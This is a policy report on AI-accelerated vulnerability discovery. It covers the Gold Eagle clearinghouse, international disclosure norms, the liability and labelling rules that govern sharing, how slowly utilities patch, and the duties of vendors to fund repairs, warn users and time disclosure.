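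The best-known case against keeping vulnerabilities secret is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The NSA was not solely responsible, because the victims had had two months to install the patch. But if the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer machines would probably still have been vulnerable.

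An agency with a strong AI model can find many more security flaws, so it has more opportunities to keep some secret. But others with similar models may soon find the same flaws, which makes each secret less useful and more dangerous to keep. An agency that accepted this reasoning would disclose more flaws and keep the rest secret for weeks instead of years.

A participant worried about this conflict can tell the vendor before it tells any government. Under the US charter, the equities board then has no decision to make, and the vendor can work on a patch. If attacks have begun or the vendor does not reply, the participant may still need to warn a government, but it could send only a limited notice without the exploit. National agencies could make participants more willing to report by promising in writing to use their reports only for defence. Outsiders would struggle to check such a promise,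 but an agency that broke it would risk receiving no more reports.

### The UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities

The closest thing to a worldwide rule is one sentence in a 2015 report by a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Paragraph 13(j) says that states should encourage "responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and share information about available remedies, in order to limit and possibly eliminate threats to information and communications technology (ICT) and the infrastructure that depends on it. The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the report, but its norms are voluntary.

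Under the norm, governments should encourage the reporting of flaws, but they need not report those their own agencies find. The norm does not define "responsible" reporting, specify who should receive reports or set a deadline. The EU can argue that it meets the norm by making vendors report attacks and warn users. China can argue that it encourages reporting to vendors and requires them to fix the flaws. China's limit on sharing undisclosed flaws abroad is consistent with the norm's wording, which calls for states to share information about remedies but does not mention flaws that have none yet.

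Keeping a flaw secret is harder to reconcile with the norm's purpose, since a vendor that is unaware of the flaw will not produce a remedy. However, the text does not forbid keeping a flaw secret or using it against another state. A separate norm in the same report, paragraph 13(f), opposes cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure contrary to international law. It is less clear whether that norm covers spying on an electricity company without damaging anything.

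In 2021 a second UN group added guidance suggesting that states consider impartial legal frameworks for handling vulnerabilities, limits on the commercial trade in them, and legal protection for researchers. The published American and British processes are steps towards such a framework, but they are less than fully impartial because foreign users have no voice on the boards. The guidance also lets each state decide whether to consider foreign users' interests. A Portuguese water company could cite the norm when asking Washington or Beijing for a warning, but either government could refuse without breaking it.

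## Clearinghouses and the exchange of findings between countries

No foreign government has to warn the Portuguese water company about a flaw in its equipment, so the company depends on organisations that pass findings on voluntarily. A clearinghouse is set up to do this on a large scale, collecting findings from many sources, checking and ranking them, and passing them to the people who must act. The US government opened one, called Gold Eagle, in July 2026, after industry groups had started several of their own.

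Older kinds of organisation do some of the same work as a clearinghouse. A vulnerability database lists flaws, most of them already public, so that anyone can check whether their software has one. An information-sharing centre circulates warnings among companies in a single industry, such as banking or water. An emergency response team helps organisations that are under attack, and many national teams also coordinate disclosure. A clearinghouse takes findings from any industry, usually before they are public, and ideally tracks each one until someone fixes the flaw.

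### From intake to follow-up

Suppose a bank in Japan, an electricity company in Sweden and a researcher in Brazil all find the same flaw in an open-source library within a month. For each report, the clearinghouse records the library version, the supporting evidence and any limits the sender has set on who may see it. It then looks for duplicates, which can be hard to recognise because the bank may have reported a crash and the researcher a leak of passwords, both caused by the same line of code. If the clearinghouse merges reports of two different flaws by mistake, the maintainer may repair one and never learn of the other.

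An engineer then reproduces the flaw on a test system to confirm it, which has to be done only once instead of three times. The clearinghouse ranks the flaw by how much damage an attack could do, how many important systems run the library, and whether attackers are already using it. Routing means deciding who hears of the flaw and when, usually starting with the maintainer. Finally, somebody has to check that the maintainer has replied, that the patch works and that the vendors have passed it on, or the backlog just moves from one organisation to another.

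Duplicate reports also help to estimate how many flaws remain unreported. Suppose one finder reports 200 flaws in a program, another independently reports 150, and 30 are on both lists. The second finder has found 15% of the flaws the first reported. If it has also found about 15% of all the flaws in the program, the total is about 1,000 (150 ÷ 0.15), of which about 680 are still unreported. The true number is probably higher if both finders used the same model, because they would tend to find the same flaws. Only an organisation that sees many finders' reports can make this estimate. A large overlap also suggests that an attacker could soon find the duplicated flaws too.

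### Treasury, CISA and the Department of War

Executive Order 14409, the June order on advanced AI, also provided for the clearinghouse. The order's Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it in consultation with the White House's National Cyber Director, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA. The clearinghouse's tasks are to keep participants from duplicating scans of the same code, to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and to coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

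On 14 July the White House (2026) announced that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws, using the agencies' existing powers and resources. A senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said that engineers from industry and government were working together to rank and fix the flaws. Mythos would be among the models used to search for them. The clearinghouse's managers were still building a system to distribute findings without leaks.

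The choice of the Treasury as lead agency surprised many specialists. One reason for the choice is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Katie Moussouris, a longtime expert on disclosure who runs Luta Security, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury has neither a mission to coordinate vulnerabilities nor relationships with the researchers and vendors involved. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor pointed out that Congress had given this role to CISA, and said the government should restaff that agency instead.

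It is not clear who runs Gold Eagle from day to day. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration did not say at the launch. CISA has since said it helps to run the clearinghouse, and the law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers. The arrangement could change again, because in late November the White House was reorganising its cyber operations and policy structure after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

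For participants abroad, the most important unknown is what the NSA can see. If its staff can read findings before the vendor is told, a flaw reported for repair could enter the equities process.

### How VINCE fits in

Gold Eagle relies on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a secure website where finders, vendors and coordinators discuss individual flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, hosts VINCE, and CISA sponsors it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* states that people may report anonymously, although this limits how much they can take part in the discussion.

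Accounts differ on how Gold Eagle and VINCE fit together. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive called VINCE the core of the programme and reported that anyone could use it to submit flaws to Gold Eagle. A month later, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) described Gold Eagle as a tool that screens and organises submissions. Wiley notes that CISA has also told people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure. These accounts are compatible if Gold Eagle is software that sorts large numbers of AI findings and VINCE is where people then work on individual cases.

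A shortage of analysts may limit how quickly clearinghouses can handle reports. Moussouris warned that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Software can group duplicates and suggest a ranking, but people still have to spend time persuading reluctant vendors to act.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carried a notice that CISA would launch VINCE-NT, a successor to the current platform, on 17 September. After 17 November, anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use the new platform, while the old one would remain a way to reach CERT/CC. It is not clear from the notice which of the two Gold Eagle would use.

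### What Gold Eagle has achieved so far

The government has revealed little about Gold Eagle since 14 August, when a CISA fact sheet described what the software does but gave no results. By early December it had apparently not published how many findings the clearinghouse had received, how many were duplicates, or how many flaws were fixed as a result. Moussouris had urged officials in August to establish a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

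The government had not named the members either, although Anthropic has said it would take part. There also seem to be no published rules on confidentiality or on how Gold Eagle ranks flaws. The ranking could matter a great deal abroad. If Gold Eagle considers only damage to American infrastructure, it will give low priority to a flaw in a pump controller that is common in Portugal but rare in the United States.

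No public statement seems to settle whether foreign companies or governments can join. The White House described the corporate partners as "American critical infrastructure companies", but the order's instructions for the clearinghouse contain no nationality requirement. Foreigners can probably take part in some of the work. A researcher in Brazil can submit a finding, and CERT/CC would normally contact a German vendor about a flaw in its product, because nobody else could fix it. The Portuguese water company could also report a flaw, but has no clear way to receive the ranked warnings that Gold Eagle promises to American operators.

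Specialists doubted that Gold Eagle would help much with the early stages of the work. Researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers, so Moussouris thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, called the worry about false findings "probably a bit outdated", since experienced users of Mythos had become much better at recognising them. The ENISA and CERT-EU reviews support his view, since maintainers confirmed nearly all the flaws they assessed. But both cases involved skilled users, and a clearinghouse that accepts anonymous reports will receive worse ones.

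Using Gold Eagle to tell people about patches had more support. Governments know which industries foreign attackers are targeting, so they can help developers decide what to fix first. They can also suggest other protections to operators that cannot patch. When users write their own patches for versions that the maintainer no longer supports, a clearinghouse could tell others about them. This service would be just as useful abroad, and would reveal little to attackers if the flaw were already public.

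### Akrites, Athena and the public catalogues

The Linux Foundation created Akrites, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and other technology companies, to help open-source projects find and handle vulnerabilities. Chainguard launched Athena, which also coordinates work on open-source flaws, with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have a similar project called Lightwell. Stamos sees these efforts as proof that the government need not step in. Lorenc hopes they can work with Gold Eagle, and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

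That flowchart does not exist yet. The Japanese bank could report its finding to the maintainer, Akrites, Athena, Gold Eagle or Japan's own response team. If the Swedish electricity company reported the same finding to a different one of these, neither recipient would recognise the duplicate unless the two compared lists.

| Organisation | Who runs it | Money or other support | Foreign participation |
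|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and Department of War | Existing US government resources | Anyone may report; membership unclear |
| VINCE | Carnegie Mellon University | CISA | Anyone may report |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Membership rules unclear |
| Athena | Chainguard | Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorganChase and others | Membership rules unclear |
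| CVE | MITRE, a US non-profit | CISA | Foreign organisations assign numbers |
| EU vulnerability database | ENISA | EU budget | Anyone may read it |
| EU network of response teams | National teams and CERT-EU | National and EU budgets | By agreement with non-EU countries |

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each flaw a number, so that people in different countries know they are discussing the same one. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. Hundreds of vendors, research groups and national teams in dozens of countries can assign the numbers, but the system depends on US government money. In April 2025 its contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. That September, CISA argued that the government should keep leading the programme because private organisations have conflicts of interest, and promised more international participation. DiMolfetta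 (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that Congress has since considered giving the system a firmer legal basis, though officials warned against rules that would make it hard to adapt.

AI is also straining the vulnerability catalogues. CISA has acknowledged in a directive that CVE is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Geller (2026) reported in September, in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, that the agency was dropping its weekly lists to help companies focus on the most important flaws. Another US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, now adds context to only some of the flaws in its own database. Small utilities abroad that relied on these free American services have to sort more of the flaws themselves.

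The EU opened a vulnerability database in May 2025, partly to reduce this dependence. ENISA runs it, and the entries give CVE numbers alongside European ones. The database covers publicly known flaws, so it doesn't help during an embargo. To coordinate disclosure of flaws that aren't yet public, EU law requires each member state to name a response team. If a flaw could seriously affect several member states, their coordinating teams must work together through the EU's network of response teams. This arrangement is the closest existing thing to a cross-border clearinghouse, although each team keeps its own staff and cases. Teams may also exchange information with counterparts outside the EU.

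### Legal protection for companies that share

Reporting a flaw creates a record that the company knew about it. If attackers later exploit the flaw, customers may sue, and a regulator may ask why the repair took so long. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, relayed a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that sending flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to both lawsuits and questions from regulators. Banks have particular reason to be careful because one of their main US regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is part of the Treasury.

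The main US protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA. The Act shields companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" with each other or the federal government. Indicators include information needed to identify a security vulnerability, so the term should cover most findings, and a patch or workaround is likely to count as a defensive measure. Regulators may not use the shared information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but it may inform new security rules.

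The Act's long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since passed short extensions, with several lapses in between. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a longer renewal unless it limits government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December, but banks, utilities and other industries want one through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). On 8 December the House of Representatives introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan to lead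 the committee when Democrats take control next year. She has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal, so the prospects for that renewal are improving.

The senior official at Gold Eagle's launch said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. So far, uncertainty about the Act seems to have done less damage than that suggests. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call he had not seen much change in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might be discouraging new organisations from starting. That would be a serious problem for Gold Eagle, which needs thousands of companies that have never shared findings with the government.

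Some specialists want clearer protection. Shane Barney, a former government security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies might hesitate most to share information about flaws that have no fix yet. A clearinghouse most needs to receive these findings early.

The Act does not exclude foreign companies, but it protects them less because it cannot stop a Japanese regulator or a Portuguese court from using what they reported. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act contains a narrower protection, under which merely reporting a flaw does not increase the reporter's liability. The Japanese bank would therefore need legal advice in at least two countries before it shared its finding, while the maintainer waited.

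### Handling labels

A company also wants to control who sees a finding after it has shared it. The usual tool is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains:

- **TLP:RED:** only the individual people who receive the information.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT:** people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER:** people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients.
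- **TLP:GREEN:** the recipient's wider community, but not the public.
- **TLP:CLEAR:** anyone.

A small difference in a warning's label can determine whether an operator receives it in time. If the library's maintainer warns the German vendor under TLP:AMBER, the vendor can alert the Portuguese water company because it is a client, but the vendor would not be allowed to do so under TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

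The labels work across borders because many national teams and companies already use them, but they aren't legally binding. A recipient that ignores one risks only its reputation and future access to information, unless it has signed a contract. A label cannot override a legal duty to report. If attackers were using the flaw, the German vendor would have to send the early warning required by EU law even if the information was marked TLP:RED.

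Governments share unrestricted material most readily. On 15 July, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies jointly issued CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), marked TLP:CLEAR. The next day, WaterISAC, the information-sharing centre for American water utilities, summarised it in *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026). The guide explains how software makers can receive and handle reports, and suggests that those without a programme use a coordinator such as CISA. This kind of cooperation is easy because the agencies share methods and don't have to show each other unrepaired flaws.

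### Should there be one international clearinghouse?

One argument for a single international clearinghouse is that maintainers would deal with one queue instead of hearing about the same flaw from Anthropic, a bank, two national agencies and Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse could also compare findings from every country and see how often different people found the same flaws. It could warn countries that have no participant in Glasswing or Daybreak. No American programme has a duty to warn them. Moussouris, though critical of Gold Eagle, thinks a well-run clearinghouse could "convert AI noise into defensive signal".

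She also gives the main argument against a clearinghouse, which is that attackers who now have to break into more than a thousand projects and companies could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". How many flaws they could steal depends on how long the clearinghouse keeps each one. On average, the number it holds equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days it keeps them. To take invented figures, if 100 confirmed flaws arrived each day and it kept the details for 60 days, until a patch was ready, it would hold 6,000. If it deleted the details after five days, once the maintainer had them, it would hold 500. Large stores of flaws already exist, such as Anthropic's backlog of unreported findings, so a clearinghouse would add to the danger mainly if it copied them all into one more place.

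Governments cannot assume that they would protect such a store well. The incident that Federal News Network reported in November hit systems at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime. Treasury also leads the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, so the incident is a warning even if it did not affect Gold Eagle.

Trust in the staff is a harder problem, because better security cannot solve it. American officials would not willingly send an unrepaired Windows flaw to an office where Chinese and Russian engineers could read it, and Chinese officials would be just as reluctant to let American engineers read about a flaw in Huawei equipment. Even an honest employee may have relatives at home whom a government can threaten. The clearinghouse could admit only countries that trust each other, but that would exclude many of the countries it was supposed to inform.

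The alternative is to link national organisations that keep the details of unrepaired flaws to themselves and share only remedies. If Sweden's response team received the finding about the grid controllers, it would work privately with the maintainer and vendors, wherever they were. The other national teams would all receive the patch, a list of affected versions and advice on temporary protection at the same time. A thief who broke into one team's systems would get only that team's cases. Chinese participants could probably join too, because China's limit on sharing covers undisclosed vulnerabilities, and publishing a patch usually makes the flaw public.

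Under this arrangement, several teams may spend weeks confirming the same flaw without knowing that others are doing so. They could try to avoid this duplication by comparing fingerprints, short codes computed from the product, file and function where the flaw is. But an attacker who obtained a fingerprint could compute the codes for every function in a well-known program until one matched, so the teams would need a method that reveals matches only to them. They would also all have to describe a flaw's location in exactly the same way for the fingerprints to match.

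Teams that waited for a patch before warning others would also often reach people who were already under attack. Cybersecurity Dive cites a March finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches lagged behind exploits by seven days on average. The network would need an exception for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and it would need to routinely send limited notices before a patch is ready. Countries without a capable national team would still need somebody to turn these notices into advice for their utilities.

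For now, linked organisations are the better choice, mainly because they need much less trust and many of the parts already exist, including CVE numbers, the Traffic Light Protocol and the EU's network of response teams. CERT/CC's exchanges with foreign coordinators could also grow into a wider network. The United States could contribute most simply by publishing Gold Eagle's remedies and priorities when it sends them to American companies. It could do this without admitting any foreign members, and the Portuguese water company would at least know which pumps to protect first.

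## Repair at utilities and in countries that patch slowly

A warning helps an operator only if the operator can act on it. If a Portuguese water company can't stop its pumps to install a vendor's patch until spring, the patch's release makes the company less safe for several months, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

### From a patch to an attack

An attacker can work back from a patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program, which often differ only slightly. If the new version checks the length of a message before copying it into memory, the old version probably did not, so the attacker sends the old version a message that is too long to see what happens. Commercial vendors usually release only machine code, which is harder to read, but software can compare that too. Open-source projects publish every change, so attackers may be able to study a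 library's fix before the German vendor has added it to its controllers.

Public descriptions of a flaw help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, a program that health ministries in dozens of mostly lower-income countries use to collect data from clinics. The entry's title names the feature and the type of input at fault. Ministries need this information to judge whether the flaw affects them. But those that run their own copies must install the fix themselves, and until they do, the same information can help attackers target them.

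Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that hackers can now use AI to create exploits for new vulnerabilities within minutes. Mandiant found that patches lagged behind exploits by seven days on average, but this figure is less useful for judging how much time operators have once a patch is out, because it covers only flaws that were exploited and mixes attacks that began before the patch with attacks that began afterwards. Operators would be wise to assume, as Project Zero does, that a patch reveals the flaw almost immediately.

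Most flaws are never used in an attack. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and reported known attacks on only two. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) says one was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and the other in the file server Rejetto. The true number is probably higher, since victims do not notice or report every attack. Even so, an operator that can install only a few patches a year gains more by choosing the right ones than by trying to install them all.

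### Why utilities and hospitals patch slowly

A software company can update its own servers in minutes and undo the change if something breaks, but a water company has to keep supplying water. *Value of Gold Eagle Vulnerability Clearinghouse is Coordination*, by the industrial security firm Claroty, explains that such operators can rarely accept downtime and that a patch can cause cascading failures, in which one fault sets off others. A pump controller that restarts with the wrong settings could empty a tank or burst a pipe, so engineers test the patch on spare equipment, if they have any, and wait for a planned shutdown.

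Safety certification slows patching further. A manufacturer may have certified a ventilator, or a system that shuts down an overheating boiler, with one version of its software. Even a small change can require new tests, and a hospital that makes the change without the manufacturer's agreement may lose the certification or the warranty.

The equipment is also old. Dragos points out that industrial software stays in service much longer than office software. The operator depends on the vendor for any patch, and by the time a patch is needed, the vendor may have gone out of business or stopped supporting the product.

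Many industrial vendors also started late. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May that makers of operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes, were pressing for access to Mythos after the first round had largely excluded them. Willing's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Nozomi Networks, which protects industrial systems, had joined the project by July and warned that AI models were uncovering flaws faster than organisations could respond.

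A country patches slowly when many of its operators have these problems at once. It may have only a handful of engineers who can service a particular controller, or a local distributor that passes on the vendor's updates late and in a foreign language. There seem to be no public data comparing how quickly countries install patches for flaws that Mythos found.

### Protecting equipment without a patch

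Operators that can't patch rely on compensating controls, which make a flaw harder to reach without removing it. The simplest is to isolate the device. The water company could disconnect its pump controllers from outside networks, or put them behind a firewall that accepts commands only from the control room. Its staff might then have to drive out to read the gauges, and the vendor in Germany could no longer diagnose faults remotely.

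The operator may also be able to block the vulnerable function. If the flaw is in the controller's built-in web page, for example, the operator can switch the page off and keep running the pumps. It can also install a filter that discards dangerous messages before they reach the controller, but writing the filter requires knowing what those messages look like, and a limited notice sent before the patch omits that information. Operators can isolate equipment early, but they often can't block an attack precisely until attackers have the details too.

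In May Anthropic advised defenders to strengthen measures that do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. These measures suit operators that patch slowly because they also protect against the familiar weaknesses that attackers using AI were mostly exploiting in November.

Isolation works less well against attackers who are already inside. Anthropic noted in October that state-sponsored groups have spent years gaining footholds in critical infrastructure. A technician can also bring in malicious software on a laptop, bypassing the firewall, or open a connection for a repair and forget to close it. So for most equipment, isolation is a way to gain time until the next shutdown.

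### How many findings have led to repairs

Anthropic publishes detailed counts for the open-source software it scans itself, but it has published only totals for Glasswing partners, who examine their own products and some open-source code.

| Stage | Anthropic's own open-source scanning, to 2 November | Glasswing partners, April to July |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Not published |
| Confirmed | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms checked | At least 129,000 |
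| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, including 3,225 without an outside check | Not published |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 | Not published |
| Installed by operators | Unknown | Unknown |

The partners' total comes from Anthropic's October announcement, which The Hacker News quotes. It is based on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. By then, the partners and Anthropic had together found more than 33,000 flaws rated critical or high.

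Partners have probably repaired a larger share of their flaws than open-source maintainers have, because a company can fix its own code without waiting for a volunteer. In Claude Security's first three weeks, its customers used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to who owned the code. But outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of the 129,000 without a count of the partners' patches.

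VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 217 repairs in the open-source work and called the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference between that count and the figure of 629 to different measures. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has since released a patch.

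Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 in two months is therefore not evidence that other people were finding the flaws first, although VulnCheck interpreted it that way.

VulnCheck's claim about severity is better supported. According to an analysis it cited, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner were not vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. An exaggerated rating could lead a utility to use its only shutdown of the year to repair a minor flaw.

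Neither set of counts shows whether patches have been installed, and a utility's customers aren't protected until they are. Anthropic cautions that a maintainer's patch may not be in wide use. The dashboard counts a flaw in an open-source library as repaired from the day the maintainer releases the fix, even if the German vendor has not yet added it to its controllers. Anthropic could not easily count installations, because free software has no customer list and utilities are reluctant to reveal what they have left unpatched. National agencies could estimate installations better by asking the operators they supervise, or by searching the internet for devices that still run old versions.

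### One patch in two countries

Suppose a vendor releases a patch for a controller that 1,000 sites use in each of two countries. Country A halves its number of unpatched sites every 10 days, and country B every 60. After *t* days, the share still exposed is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the number of days it takes to halve. After 30 days, A has halved its number three times, leaving 12.5% of its sites exposed. B is halfway through its first 60-day period, and about 71% of its sites remain exposed.

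| Days after release | Exposed in A | Exposed in B | Exposed in B after advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 53% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 71% | 42% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 50% | 30% |
| 180 | Almost none | 12.5% | 7.5% |

The last column assumes that the vendor warns B's operators 14 days before releasing the patch, while still testing it. The warning names the controller and recommends temporary protection, and operators isolate the controller at 40% of the sites. Isolated sites install the patch at the same pace as the rest. Thirty days after the release, 424 of B's sites are exposed instead of 707.

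This benefit and the harm from a leak can both be measured in site-days, where one site-day is one site exposed for one day. Without the notice, B has about 25,400 site-days of exposure in the first 30 days after the release. The notice prevents about 10,100 of them, plus more in later months.

Suppose somebody leaks the notice after seven days, and an attacker uses it to find the flaw at once. Nobody will have a patch for another week. A's operators received no warning, so all 1,000 of their sites are exposed for those seven days, or 7,000 site-days. If B's operators isolate sites at a steady rate, an average of about 700 are exposed that week, or 4,900 site-days. The leak therefore adds about 11,900 site-days of exposure, more than the notice saves in its first month.

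On these figures, the notice is worth sending if the chance of such a leak is below about 85% (10,100 divided by 11,900). If B's sites belonged to 200 operators, each with the 1% monthly chance of a leak assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak in two weeks would be about 60%, though not every leak would lead to an attack, because the notice omits how the flaw works.

The average also does not show that A suffers more than half the harm from a leak and gets none of the benefit. The vendor could make this fairer by warning A's operators too, but more people could then leak the notice.

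### Duties to pay, warn and wait

Participants in an AI cyber defence programme find flaws that other people often have to repair. Developers could correct this imbalance by making access conditional on certain duties, and governments could press developers to do so.

One possible duty is to fund repairs. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic promised up to 25 times as much in model usage credits as it gave in cash to open-source organisations. Its August fund is meant partly for patching widely used open-source projects, but it also pays in credits and is starting with a few large grants. Credits can help maintainers write patches, though these also need testing because AI-written patches can introduce new risks, as The Hacker News notes. Credits do not pay for an engineer to visit a pumping station. If each of B's 1,000 sites takes two working days to test and update, the country needs about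 nine engineers for a year.

The objection to this duty is that the finder did not create the flaw. If finding a flaw meant paying to fix it, fewer people would look, while attackers would carry on as before. Vendors would also avoid paying to repair faulty products they sold. These are good reasons to exempt individual finders and make commercial vendors pay for their own patches. They apply less to code that volunteers maintain and large companies use for free, or to a utility whose vendor has disappeared. The developer earns money from the model, so it could help in both cases without charging anyone for a finding. In June Anthropic promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to repairing them and deploying the patches. Sending out engineers under its October infrastructure programme is a voluntary step in that direction.

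A vendor that accepts access could also be required to warn its users abroad when it warns those at home. The EU's reporting rules require a vendor to warn users only once attackers are exploiting a flaw. Vendors can object that they often do not know who their users are, because distributors resell the equipment and other manufacturers build it into their own products. A warning could also reach attackers, or alarm operators who have no way to respond.

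Most of these problems are manageable once the patch is out, because attackers can already study it and a warning gives them little extra. The vendor could write to its registered customers, distributors and national response teams, and publish the same advice for everyone else, including ways to protect equipment that nobody can patch yet. This is the easiest of the three duties to justify, since it requires little of the vendor and could keep an operator from first learning of the flaw during an attack.

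The most demanding duty would be to set the publication date according to how quickly the slowest essential operators can patch. Supporters can point to country B, where half the sites are still exposed two months after the release. They could argue that a vendor in a rich country should not choose a date that suits its fastest customers when slower ones supply drinking water or run intensive care units.

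The main objection is that waiting for the slowest leaves everyone exposed. If the vendor holds a finished patch for 30 days, all 2,000 sites stay vulnerable for that month, although A would otherwise have patched 875 of its own. Somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. B's operators cannot install a patch they do not have, so the wait helps them only if they use it to prepare. Sending them the patch in secret would let hundreds of people work out the flaw.

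A compromise is to release the patch promptly and hold back the technical details. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic will generally publish the details 30 days after the patch, instead of about 45, and may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to deploy or affects unusually many systems. Waiting gives some protection against less skilled attackers, but less as models get better at explaining what a patch changed. Waiting also delays information that operators could use to write filters.

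Vendors would do better to set the date by how long essential operators need to protect their equipment, which is usually much less than they need to patch it. A water company may need a week to isolate its pumps and half a year to update them. The vendor can often give that week's notice while it finishes testing, without holding back a patch that is ready. Some operators will not be able to isolate their equipment in that time, such as a hospital whose monitors must stay connected to the nurses' station. The vendor and the national response team could send specialists to help them instead of making everyone else wait.
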